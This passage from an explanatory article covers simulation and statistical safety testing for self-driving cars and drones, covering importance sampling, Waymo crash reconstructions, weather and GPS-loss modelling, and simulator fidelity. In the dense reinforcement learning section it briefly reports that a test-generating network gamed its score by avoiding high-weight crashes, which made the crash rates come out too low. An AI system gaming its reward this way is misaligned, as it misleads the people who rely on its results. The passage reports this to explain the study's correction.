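The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as every run that could end in a crash in reality has some chance of occurring in the simulation. If the tester leaves out a condition, the estimate omits the crashes that condition causes.

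A small chance meets the mathematical requirement but may be too small in practice. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever it hits a bird, which happens in five flights per million, and the tester has left bird strikes at their natural frequency in the simulation. The true crash rate is now six per million, but a batch of 900 runs has only a 0.45% chance of including a bird strike. Nearly every batch would therefore give an estimate of about one per million, with an apparent error of 10%.

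Once in a few hundred batches, a bird strike would occur in a run with no gust and good GPS. Such a run has a weight of about 2.5, so that single crash would raise the estimate to nearly 0.3%. These rare, large overestimates make the method correct on average, but a tester who runs only one batch probably won't see one.

The probabilities assumed for real flights can also be wrong. Gusts are common between tall buildings, where GPS reception is also poor. If the drone loses GPS in one gusty flight in ten, instead of one in 1,000, the two conditions coincide in one flight in 10,000, and the original estimate was a hundred times too low. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

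### Dense reinforcement learning

In real traffic, every nearby car can change speed or lane at any moment, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If a tester alters many of them, the weights vary wildly and a few runs dominate the estimate. To avoid this, Feng, Sun and colleagues altered as few choices as possible in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Every tenth of a second, their program picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network set the probability that that vehicle would make a dangerous move. The other vehicles behaved like the drivers in large sets of recorded traffic.

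Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. Most moments of driving contain no danger, so a network can learn nothing about crashes from them. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". They first tried it on the easier task of causing as many crashes as possible. Removing the uncritical moments cut 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned the task, which a network trained on all the data failed to do.

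The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
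| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The last two rows come from tests in which a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on a test track among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic models for these tests because their full models would have required around 10,000 laps. The first three rows, with speed-ups of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times, are therefore a better guide to what the method can do. The comparison counts only test runs, not the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

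In the first row, the car crashed in 0.32% of the altered runs, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. About 9,400 runs would have been enough if all the crashes had had the same weight, but because the weights were unequal, it took nearly ten times as many.

To check for bias, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the crash rates agreed. But at the rate they measured, those tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the check would catch a large error but could easily miss one of 20%.

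The network lost points for each crash, and more for a crash with a high weight, because such crashes make the estimate erratic. Feng and colleagues found that when the network chose its own training runs, it could improve its score by avoiding those crashes, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that selected a dangerous move 1% of the time at critical moments and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

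The study varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out weather and other conditions. On the tracks, the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and did not have to detect them. The method gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in the simulated traffic, so an inaccurate simulator would still give a wrong rate for real roads.

### Later estimates for Autoware

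Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose the sampling distribution. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) used normalizing flows, a kind of neural network that learns probability distributions, and also needed fewer tests to estimate the collision rate reliably.

The Michigan group behind the 2023 study has since applied importance sampling to whole trips through a simulated Mcity. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in the area, who have about 3 crashes per million miles. Autoware's rate is a poor guide to that of commercial robotaxis, which the researchers expect to perform better.

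*TeraSim* (2025), which introduced the simulator, had estimated that Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio has since halved, mainly because the human rate used for comparison rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The two estimates may not be independent, since both come from 936 hours of computing.

Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 kinds of scenario. It had no collisions in six of them, including cut-ins and traffic lights, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the runs where one crossed away from a crosswalk. Overall, about 22% of runs ended in a collision. Adding 400 traffic-light runs, which Autoware always passed, would have lowered that rate to 14% without any change to the software. The estimate per mile depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is, but not on the mix of scenarios chosen for a test suite.

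In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the error rates of simulated human drivers to match crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure. This agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but it is only weak evidence that the drivers would behave realistically around an automated car. As in the track tests, Autoware received the true positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by poor detection.

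The laps also exposed an unexpected fault. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### Aircraft and drones

To estimate the risk per flight hour, aviation researchers multiply the chance of a near-collision once two aircraft have come close by how often aircraft come that close. The 0.017% given earlier for ACAS X, from nearly six million encounters, is an estimate of that chance. If every encounter counted equally, the estimate is based on about 1,000 near-collisions and has a relative error of about 3%. With one such encounter per 1,000 flight hours (an invented figure), the risk would be 1.7 near-collisions per 10 million hours.

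Comparable public work on small drones is scarce. In the obstacle tests described earlier, a drone came too close to a box in about 10% of random layouts. But a program generated those layouts without surveying the places where drones fly, so the 10% cannot be converted into a risk per flight hour. The conversion would require data on how often a delivery drone encounters narrow gaps, strong gusts and GPS loss, separately and together.

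### The case for a statistical foundation

Zhao and colleagues argue that testers cannot tell from scenario-based testing, as practised, when to stop or how much risk remains. They also question whether it always makes a vehicle safer than mile-based testing does. They use "mile-based testing" to mean sampling situations as often as they naturally occur, on the road or in simulation.

Their argument draws on Edward Adams's study of IBM's large software systems, which worked out how often each fault caused a failure. According to Zhao and colleagues, more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, says Adams's data show that a third of the problems customers reported between 1975 and 1980 came from faults that rare. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise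 Adams's result as showing that a small proportion of faults caused most failures in use.

Fixing one fault that appears once every five years prevents as many failures as fixing 1,000 faults that each appear once every 5,000 years. A search that finds hundreds of very rare crashes might therefore do little to make the vehicle safer.

Adams, however, counted failures, not the harm they caused. Developers of driving software can't dismiss 5,000-year bugs as easily as IBM could. At an average of 25 mph, 5,000 years of driving is about 1.1 billion miles. If a fault killed someone each time it appeared, a dozen such faults would together match the human death rate of one per 92 million miles.

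Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare the two approaches. The software has one fault, and developers remove it completely if any test triggers it. Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios and a budget of 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testing gives each logical scenario 100 tests, while mile-based testing follows real frequencies. The fault affects 1% of the cases in a single logical scenario:

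| That scenario's share of real driving | Mile-based: chance of finding the fault | Scenario-based: chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Scenario-based testing does better when the affected scenario makes up less than 1% of driving, the share it would have if all 100 scenarios were equally common. But the fault in the first row would make the car fail in only one real scenario in a million if nobody found it, while the fault in the second row would make it fail in one in 500. Scenario-based testing has a 37% chance of missing the second fault.

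The equal split understates how well scenario-based testing can perform. A sensible team would run more tests on common scenarios, and an automated search would concentrate on the cases most likely to fail. Zhao and colleagues take this into account and conclude that neither approach is always better.

### What defenders of scenario testing can reply

One reply is that scenario tests serve a different purpose. Liu and colleagues compare theirs to a driving test, which checks basic skills and does not predict how often the driver will crash. Such tests also don't have to focus on unusual situations. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

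They do attach a confidence level to a pass, but only by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Many of the autopilots in the coverage section were not that consistent. Without that assumption, passing 36 randomly chosen cut-ins, the number in their suite, would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails fewer than 8% of such cut-ins.

A low overall failure rate can hide an unacceptable failure. A car could crash less often than human drivers and still hit every child who runs out from behind a van. The EU's cut-in rule therefore requires the car to avoid the collision however rare the situation is.

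Drawing on two mathematical results from 1993, Ladkin argues that statistical testing can't establish a rate below one failure per million hours unless testers already had good reason to believe it, and that testing "smarter" doesn't remove this limit. Importance sampling is consistent with his argument, because it saves runs by using outside knowledge of how often gusts or dangerous manoeuvres occur, and its estimate is only as good as that knowledge.

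The operational profile also changes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, for instance when roadworks start or a company enters a new city. Testers can adjust their estimates for this if they keep the results for each scenario separate. Suppose a car fails in one in 1,000 wet cut-ins and one in 100,000 dry ones. If 5% of cut-ins in a city happen in the wet, the car fails in about one in 17,000 overall. The team can calculate, without running another test, that this would rise to about one in 2,500 in a city where 40% are wet.

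## Simulating extreme weather, GPS loss and collisions

A simulated failure rate for cases where another vehicle cuts in on a wet road is of little use unless the simulated rain affects the car's sensors and tyres roughly as real rain does. Simulated GPS loss and other drivers' behaviour in the last second before a crash need to be similarly realistic. A tester can add any of these conditions with a few settings, but the settings often reproduce only part of the condition.

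### Fog, rain, snow and glare

In a hand-built world, testers set the rain, fog and height of the sun, and the graphics engine draws the result. They can also simulate bad weather by using formulas to alter the images and lidar points in a recording made in clear weather.

Fog has the simplest formula. It dims the light from an object and adds grey light of its own:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

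where I is the colour of a pixel in the fog, J its colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so β is 2.996 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 50 m, β is 0.06 per metre. A lorry 25 m away then keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 50 m away keeps 5%.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo from 25 m is only 5% as strong as in clear air. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a dark car at 100 m on a clear day would detect it at about 24 m in this fog, if the fog dims laser light as much as visible light. The fog also reflects some of the pulse, so the simulator has to add false points close to the sensor. Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are much longer than the droplets are wide, so a simulator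 can leave the radar data unchanged and still be roughly right. Doing the same in heavy rain would overestimate how well radar works, because heavy rain weakens the waves and adds false echoes.

The pass criterion should follow from these distances. A car that relies on lidar in this fog has to be able to stop within 24 m. With braking at 6 m/s² and the delays in the EU's cut-in rule, it can drive no faster than about 56 km/h. A car that drives at 80 km/h should fail even if it meets no obstacle.

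Rain and snow are harder to model because their effects last. A simple simulator deletes lidar points at random and adds false ones where snowflakes would be. If this makes the software miss a pedestrian in 30% of frames, at ten frames a second, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a whole second is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But a large drop or a lump of slush on the sensor's cover can hide the same direction for a second or more, so all ten frames are lost together. Only this longer loss is dangerous, though the average loss could be the same in both cases.

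Simulating glare requires modeling the camera as well as the sun. A red traffic light in front of a low sun disappears from the image because the pixels around it reach their maximum value, and a simulated camera without that limit would still show it. The tester also has to place the sun directly behind the traffic light, since random choices of time and street will seldom produce that alignment.

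### Grip and standing water

A wet road that only looks wet tests the cameras and not the brakes. In CARLA, the weather settings change the camera images but leave the physics alone, so a tester who wants a slippery road has to lower the tyres' grip separately. The difference is large. With typical values for grip, a car braking from 40 mph needs these distances, not counting its reaction time:

| Surface | Grip (share of the car's weight) | Braking distance |
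|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 20 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 33 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 82 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 163 m |

In deep water, a tyre above a certain speed rides up on the water and loses nearly all its grip. A rule of thumb from aircraft tyres estimates this speed, in mph, as 10.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). For a car tyre at 32 psi, that is about 59 mph. If a simulator reduces grip by the same percentage at every speed, a car that drives into a puddle at 65 mph will still brake and steer, and the test will pass when it should fail.

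Judging the water's depth is the harder problem on a road like the one in Waymo's flood recall, with a 40 mph limit. To stop before the water, the car has to recognise from more than 33 m away that it is too deep. The simulator stores the exact depth, which the test oracle can use, but the driving software has to infer it from a reflective surface. The test's value therefore depends on how realistically the simulator renders reflections, ripples and half-covered kerbs.

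### Wind and gusts

Gusts cause most of the difficulty in simulating wind. A steady wind is easy to simulate because the physics model only has to calculate drag from the drone's speed relative to the moving air. The drone tilts into the wind and holds its course as long as it can tilt far enough.

The Dryden model, which aircraft engineers have used for decades, produces gusts by filtering random numbers. Along the direction of flight, each new gust speed depends on the last one:

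$$u_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{V\,\Delta t}{L}\right)u_k + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2V\,\Delta t}{L}}\;\varepsilon_k$$

where u is the gust speed, V the drone's airspeed, Δt the time step, L the typical length of a gust, σ its typical strength and ε a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At a height of 30 m, in a wind of 10 m/s measured near the ground, the standard values are about 150 m for L and 1.7 m/s for σ. A drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s therefore takes about 15 seconds to pass through a typical gust. For 95% of the time, the wind stays within 3.4 m/s of its average.

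The model describes wind over open country reasonably well but suits cities badly because it contains no buildings, and wind can change within a few metres at the corner of a tall building. It also makes violent gusts extremely rare, with a gust of 6.9 m/s having a probability of about one in 30,000 at any given moment. Testers who want a sudden gust usually add one by hand, with a smooth rise to a chosen peak.

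In the earlier example of two boxes standing 5 m apart, a drone in the middle of the gap had 1.0 m to spare beyond the 1.5 m safety distance. Suppose a gust pushes it sideways at 1.5 m/s² for one second before the flight controller has tilted it far enough to resist. The drone has then moved 0.75 m and is drifting at 1.5 m/s. If it slows at 3 m/s², it moves another 0.38 m before stopping, 1.1 m in all, and fails the test. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, it moves only 0.9 m and passes. If the simulation runs on a desktop computer that responds a tenth of a second faster than the flight computer, the drone could therefore pass a test it should fail.

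### DroneReqValidator

DroneReqValidator is a test platform that repeats a drone mission in increasingly bad conditions. Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, describe how it works:

1. The developer supplies the mission and the flight software, which runs on PX4.
2. The developer chooses the place, the wind, the light and the drones' sensors.
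3. The developer turns each requirement into a property that must hold for the whole flight, such as a minimum distance between drones, a maximum drift or a no-fly zone.
4. The platform copies the test several times and raises one condition in each copy, up to a maximum that the developer sets. For wind, it raises the speed exponentially.
5. It flies every copy in AirSim, checks the properties throughout and reports where and how each one failed.

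The researchers used it to prepare for a real search-and-rescue demonstration with four six-rotor drones at a crowded beach in August 2022. One requirement was to complete missions in a 15 mph wind. Another property limited drift to 10% in winds of 23 mph or more, and drones could land anywhere except on water. A simulated flight passed at about 23 mph but failed at 30 mph, when the wind blew the drone into the lake.

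In a second mission, at an active airbase, several drones had to stay 10 m apart and out of no-fly zones. One flight crossed a temporary no-fly zone, and the platform reported it. The researchers also flew a simulated drone in circles at 6, 9 and 13 m/s, in still air and in winds of 10 and 18 m/s, to see how much the wind distorted its path.

Agrawal and colleagues chose some tests because they expected them to fail, so the results show that the platform detects violations but are little evidence of how many unknown faults it would find. The wind result is also coarse, because the drone's limit could be anywhere between 23 and 30 mph. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so a 30 mph wind pushes 70% harder than a 23 mph one. Three more tests, each halfway between the last pass and the last failure, would narrow the range to less than 1 mph. Each test would need repeating because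 drone flights vary between runs.

The pass at 23 mph depends on AirSim's physics. Agrawal and colleagues assume the physics engine is accurate, and say that some real faults won't appear in simulation if it isn't. In *DroneReqValidator*, a shorter paper on the same platform, Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal (2023) report a small discrepancy between the movements of a real drone and its simulated counterpart. Ground heights from two map sources also disagreed at times, and some simulated drones accidentally flew below the terrain. Facilities with controlled weather could provide measurements for checking the wind model, but testing drones in them is expensive and difficult.

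Five software engineers tried the platform, and all rated its reports easy or very easy to analyse. The engineers came from the researchers' professional networks, so their ratings are only mild evidence that others would find the platform useful. The 2023 version could not yet simulate GPS failures, lost radio links or broken sensors, although its designers had found all of these in reports of real drone accidents.

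### What happens when GPS fails

"GPS loss" covers several faults, and they call for different tests:

| Fault | What the receiver reports | How a simulator produces it | What the drone should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | No position | Switches the receiver off | Rely on other sensors, or land |
| Degraded signal | A position with larger errors | Reports fewer satellites, adds noise or delay | Trust GPS less and keep further from obstacles |
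| False position | A plausible but wrong position | Shifts or freezes the reported position | Notice the conflict with other sensors |

Buildings can disrupt GPS by blocking or reflecting satellite signals. People can disrupt it by jamming, which drowns out the signal, or spoofing, which imitates it. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a receiver with 15 or more satellites is accurate to about 2 m, and accuracy falls rapidly as it loses satellites.

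A drone's position estimator combines GPS with motion sensors, a barometer, a compass and sometimes a camera that watches the ground. Many times a second, it predicts the drone's position from the motion sensors and compares the prediction with the latest GPS reading. It accepts the reading only if

$$|z - \hat z| \le g\sqrt{P + R}$$

where z is the reading, ẑ the prediction, P and R the variances of their errors and g a tolerance, often between 3 and 5. Suppose the prediction is typically off by 1 m and GPS by 2 m. With g = 5, the limit is 5 × √(1 + 4) = 11 m. If a signal reflected by a building shifts the reading by 30 m, the estimator rejects it. If the shift is 8 m, the estimator accepts it, and the drone moves to correct an error that doesn't exist.

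PX4 and ArduPilot both let testers cause GPS faults during a simulated flight. In PX4, a command can switch the GPS receiver off or freeze its output at the last reading. ArduPilot's simulator has settings that switch the receiver off, reduce the number of satellites it reports, delay its output or add an offset to the position.

### A timeline of a lost signal

Suppose a drone is flying 30 m above the ground, parallel to a railway line 20 m to its side, when GPS goes silent. The pass criterion is that it lands without reaching the railway. When the signal disappears, the estimator's position is wrong by 1 m and its speed by 0.2 m/s, both towards the railway. A tilt error of about 0.3° adds an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s². After t seconds the position error in metres is

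$$e(t) = 1 + 0.2\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05)\,t^2$$

A downward-facing camera that measures movement over the ground would stop the speed error from growing, leaving only the first two terms. The drone steers by its estimate, so its real position drifts as much as the error grows. All the figures are invented but realistic for a small drone.

| Time | Event | Error without camera | Error with camera |
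|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | GPS goes silent | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 s | Software declares GPS lost and brakes | 2.6 m | 2.0 m |
| 8 s | Drone starts descending at 1.5 m/s | 4.2 m | 2.6 m |
| 24 s | Drone without camera reaches the railway | 20 m | 5.8 m |
| 28 s | Touchdown | 26 m | 6.6 m |

Without the camera, the drone fails the test four seconds before touchdown. It would pass if it descended at 2.5 m/s, because it would land after 20 seconds with an error of 15 m. It would also pass if it braked as soon as the signal disappeared, but it would then abandon its mission every time it briefly lost GPS.

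Returning to the launch site, a common response to a lost radio link, is a poor choice after GPS loss because the drone can no longer locate the site. If the software stopped using its position estimate and only kept the drone level, the drone would drift with the wind. Once it was moving as fast as a 5 m/s crosswind, it would drift 20 m in four seconds.

Whether the drone passes depends heavily on how its motion sensors are simulated. If they are unrealistically accurate, with an acceleration error of only 0.025 m/s², the drone without a camera lands with an error of 16 m and passes. This is a real risk because simulated readings tend to be smooth. The simulated camera can also be too reliable, since a real one may have nothing to track over still water or in the dark.

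### Signal-level tests and real flights without GPS

Most real GPS failures are more complex than a simulated receiver switching off. A real receiver may lose satellites one by one, keep reporting positions for several seconds after they have become unreliable, or need half a minute to recover. To include this behaviour, engineers connect the real receiver by cable to an instrument that generates satellite signals, and vary those signals. This method, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, runs only in real time, so it makes sense to use it to learn how the receiver behaves, then copy that behaviour into the software simulation and run thousands of flights there.

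Recorded flights are another source of realistic data. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used 96 real flights, 54 of them with false GPS signals under controlled conditions. The researchers ignored the GPS data and looked for abnormal movement by the drone. They set aside 22 whole flights for testing. Given ten consecutive readings, their best model scored 97.5% on a measure that combines how many abnormal stretches it detects with how often its alerts are correct.

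More than half of the flights in that dataset contained false signals, whereas almost no ordinary flights do. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal stretches and checked one stretch per second, a 20-minute delivery flight would have 30 false alarms. The software would therefore have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. The researchers also tested the detector only on replayed logs, and they plan to run the checks in the air next.

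In October 2026, the US Navy announced that a drone had flown missions and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, using its own cameras and motion sensors. Its software recognises the ship's shape and predicts how the deck will rise and fall. Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) also describes an indoor test site where engineers check the software over a scale model of a ship before sea trials. The indoor flights use the real camera and motors but do not reproduce the spray, glare and gusts at sea. The announcement shows that such landings are possible, but it does not give the number of landings or failures, so it does not establish how reliable they are.

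### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Near-certain collisions are the hardest condition to stage, but simulations can reconstruct them from past crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), the Chandler study mentioned earlier, began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city between 2008 and 2017. It excluded crashes with missing records, altered roads, speed limits above 45 mph or no suitable car for Waymo's system to replace in simulation, which left 72.

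They called the road user who made the first unexpected move the initiator and the other one the responder. This gave 52 initiators and 39 responders for Waymo's software to replace, one at a time. Simply putting the software in the driver's place would not have worked. If the original driver approached a junction at 65 mph and the software obeys a limit of 45 mph, it arrives three seconds later over 200 m and misses the crash altogether. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing:

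1. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who wanted the work or why, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and any recorded vehicle data.
2. The researchers worked out how Waymo's software would drive the same route if the other party were absent.
3. They shifted its start so that the two would still collide if neither reacted.
4. They placed the car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, and let the software drive.
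5. The other party followed its reconstructed course and did not react to the car.

They ran each case five times and counted the worst result, although the runs barely differed.

When the software replaced the driver who initiated each crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without braking or swerving hard, mostly by staying in its lane, stopping at red lights and waiting for a proper gap in traffic. This is less impressive than it sounds, because software that obeys traffic rules will rarely repeat a drunk or speeding driver's mistake.

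The responder's role is a harder test. The software avoided 20 of the 39 crashes by ordinary careful driving and 12 by hard braking or swerving. In four others it still hit the other party, but the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in the best case and from 43 to 35 mph in the worst. The remaining three crashes did not change, because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, which could have hidden the other party. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that a slight change in timing could have reversed some results at junctions. Every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road, so the study provides no evidence on the braking distances in the table above.

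### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the drivers in those crashes were impaired, so avoiding their crashes is a weak test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and note that no real driver is that consistent.

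The model has no fixed reaction time. It estimates from data on real crashes and near-crashes how quickly a driver would realise that something unexpected was happening. It then brakes, reaching 8.3 m/s² in 0.28 seconds, and can swerve at the same time. The researchers used it in the 16 cases where Waymo's software had needed an emergency manoeuvre:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive driver model |
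|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on cases avoided, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction cases avoided, of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be due to which crashes happened to occur in Chandler. The injury figures are more informative because they also account for slower impacts. Waymo's software left 7% of the original injury risk, and the model left 16%. In all six cases where either of them crashed, the software either avoided the crash or had one with less injury risk than the model's. It did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

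The comparison leaves out everything before the emergency, because the reference model takes over the car at whatever speed and position Waymo's software had reached. If the software approaches a blind corner too fast, so does the model. A change to the software can therefore change how the reference model performs. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which describes a much larger set of over 13,000 scenarios, gives the example of a new release that slowed down in situations where the previous one had passed, which also changed when the reference model began to respond.

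### The child in Santa Monica

This limitation became the subject of a public dispute in January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica. She had run out from between stopped vehicles and reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

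If both brake as NIEON does, the human would have been braking for about 0.3 seconds at impact and the car for 0.7. The car's longer braking probably spared the girl worse injuries. But Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk before the child appeared. The regulator NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time and that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman also pointed out, in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

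A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. With NIEON's braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 4.1 m, and stopping from 15 mph takes 3.6 m. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked from the same spot, it would have stopped half a metre before the point of impact. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The board has not yet determined the cause.

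Waymo has since introduced a broader model, the Reference Driver, which it says can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict at all (Waymo, 2026). The model constantly predicts what other road users might do and changes its plan when events become too surprising. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, compared it with human data in three situations: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car pulling out from the right. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two and then tested it unchanged on the third, which is a fair test of whether it generalises.

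None of the three resembles a row of stopped cars outside a school. A useful next test would measure how fast careful people drive past such a row and check whether the Reference Driver slows down as much.

### Would the other driver have done the same?

All the crash simulations above assume that the other party would have behaved the same way whoever was driving the car. Scanlon and colleagues also removed any attempt by the other party to avoid the crash. They call this conservative, because people often brake or swerve at the last moment.

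Newer evidence supports them on braking. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that drivers in real crashes brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches, while in scenarios from two existing crash generators, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. Removing a swerve is less clearly a conservative assumption. If the automated car steers left to pass behind a turning car, and that car's driver swerves the same way, the two could collide where the simulation shows a near miss.

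The assumption is weaker still for decisions made earlier, such as when a driver waiting to turn left judges the gap in oncoming traffic. From 80 m away, a car at 60 mph arrives in 3.0 seconds and a car at 45 mph in 4.0 seconds. A driver who misjudged a speeding car might have turned safely in front of one that kept to the limit. The timing adjustment removes that extra second so that the two cars still meet, which means some of the simulated conflicts would never have happened. The set also leaves out conflicts that may arise when drivers misread an automated car's intentions or follow it too closely when it brakes.

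When a test driver takes over from the software on a real road, Waymo's engineers use simulation to estimate whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that they first simulate what the software would have done while everyone else follows their recorded paths. If the simulated car overlaps with another vehicle, such as one behind it, they can also simulate how that vehicle's driver would have responded. This avoids counting a rear-end crash that any attentive driver would have prevented, but it makes the result depend on a model of that driver. That dependence matters for the totals, because 29 of the 47 contacts that Waymo reported for 6.1 million miles in 2019 occurred only in simulation.

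### Encounter models for aircraft and drones

Mid-air collisions are too rare to reconstruct in useful numbers, so aviation researchers generate encounters from statistics. An encounter model, like the one used to test ACAS X, describes how aircraft fly when they come near each other. Researchers build it from radar tracks by measuring how often each combination of height, speed, climb rate and turn rate occurs, and how these values change from one second to the next. To produce an encounter, a program draws starting values for two aircraft, draws their changes step by step, and positions the aircraft so that they pass close to each other.

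The tester then flies each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{near-collisions with the system}}{\text{near-collisions without it}}$$

If 10,000 encounters produce 200 near-collisions without a collision avoidance system and 30 with it, the risk ratio is 0.15. The tester should also check whether the system caused any of the 30. If 25 would have happened anyway and the system caused the other five by steering a safe aircraft into danger, the tester should investigate those five first, even though the ratio looks good.

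Radar data is more useful for modelling the flight paths of airliners and light aircraft than those of delivery drones, which can hover and fly low, often where radar can't detect them. Developers can instead generate drone paths from maps, for instance along a power line that a drone might inspect. These paths show where drones could plausibly fly, but not how often they would encounter a helicopter there.

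Encounter models also assume that the other party won't react if the second aircraft just follows its sampled path. That is reasonable for a light aircraft whose pilot hasn't seen the drone, but not for two drones that both run avoidance software, because each one's manoeuvre changes what the other should do. If both climb to avoid each other, they may meet again 20 m higher, yet a test in which only one reacts would record a pass.

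## Fidelity: when a simulated result holds in the real world

A developer who tests a vehicle in simulation wants to know whether the real vehicle would get the same result. That depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulation matches the real world in the respects that matter to the test.

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose two versions of a car's software brake for a stopped lorry. On a real road, the first version would stop 0.8 m short of the lorry, and the second would hit it because it needs another 0.3 m to stop. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong and shorten both stopping distances by 0.5 m, the two versions stop 1.3 m and 0.2 m short of the lorry. The simulator ranks them correctly but passes one that would crash.

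*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, likewise concludes that how much an error matters depends on how developers use the result. Finding bugs, comparing versions, passing or failing a vehicle and estimating risk all need different evidence.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The reality gap is the difference between the system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. It can come from the physics, the sensors, the behaviour of other road users or the timing.

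Errors in a simulator's physics change how the simulated vehicle responds to a command. In an experiment described below, researchers gave a model car and its simulated copy the same steering commands. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car's radius was 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. The simulation was probably more accurate for right turns because the researchers had used right turns to tune it.

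Errors in the simulated sensors give the software unrealistic input, for instance when a camera image is too clean. The simulation can also misrepresent how others behave, for instance if a simulated pedestrian always crosses at a steady pace when real ones hesitate. Timing is wrong if the software runs faster on the test computer than in the vehicle. In the earlier gust example, this could let a drone pass a test it should fail.

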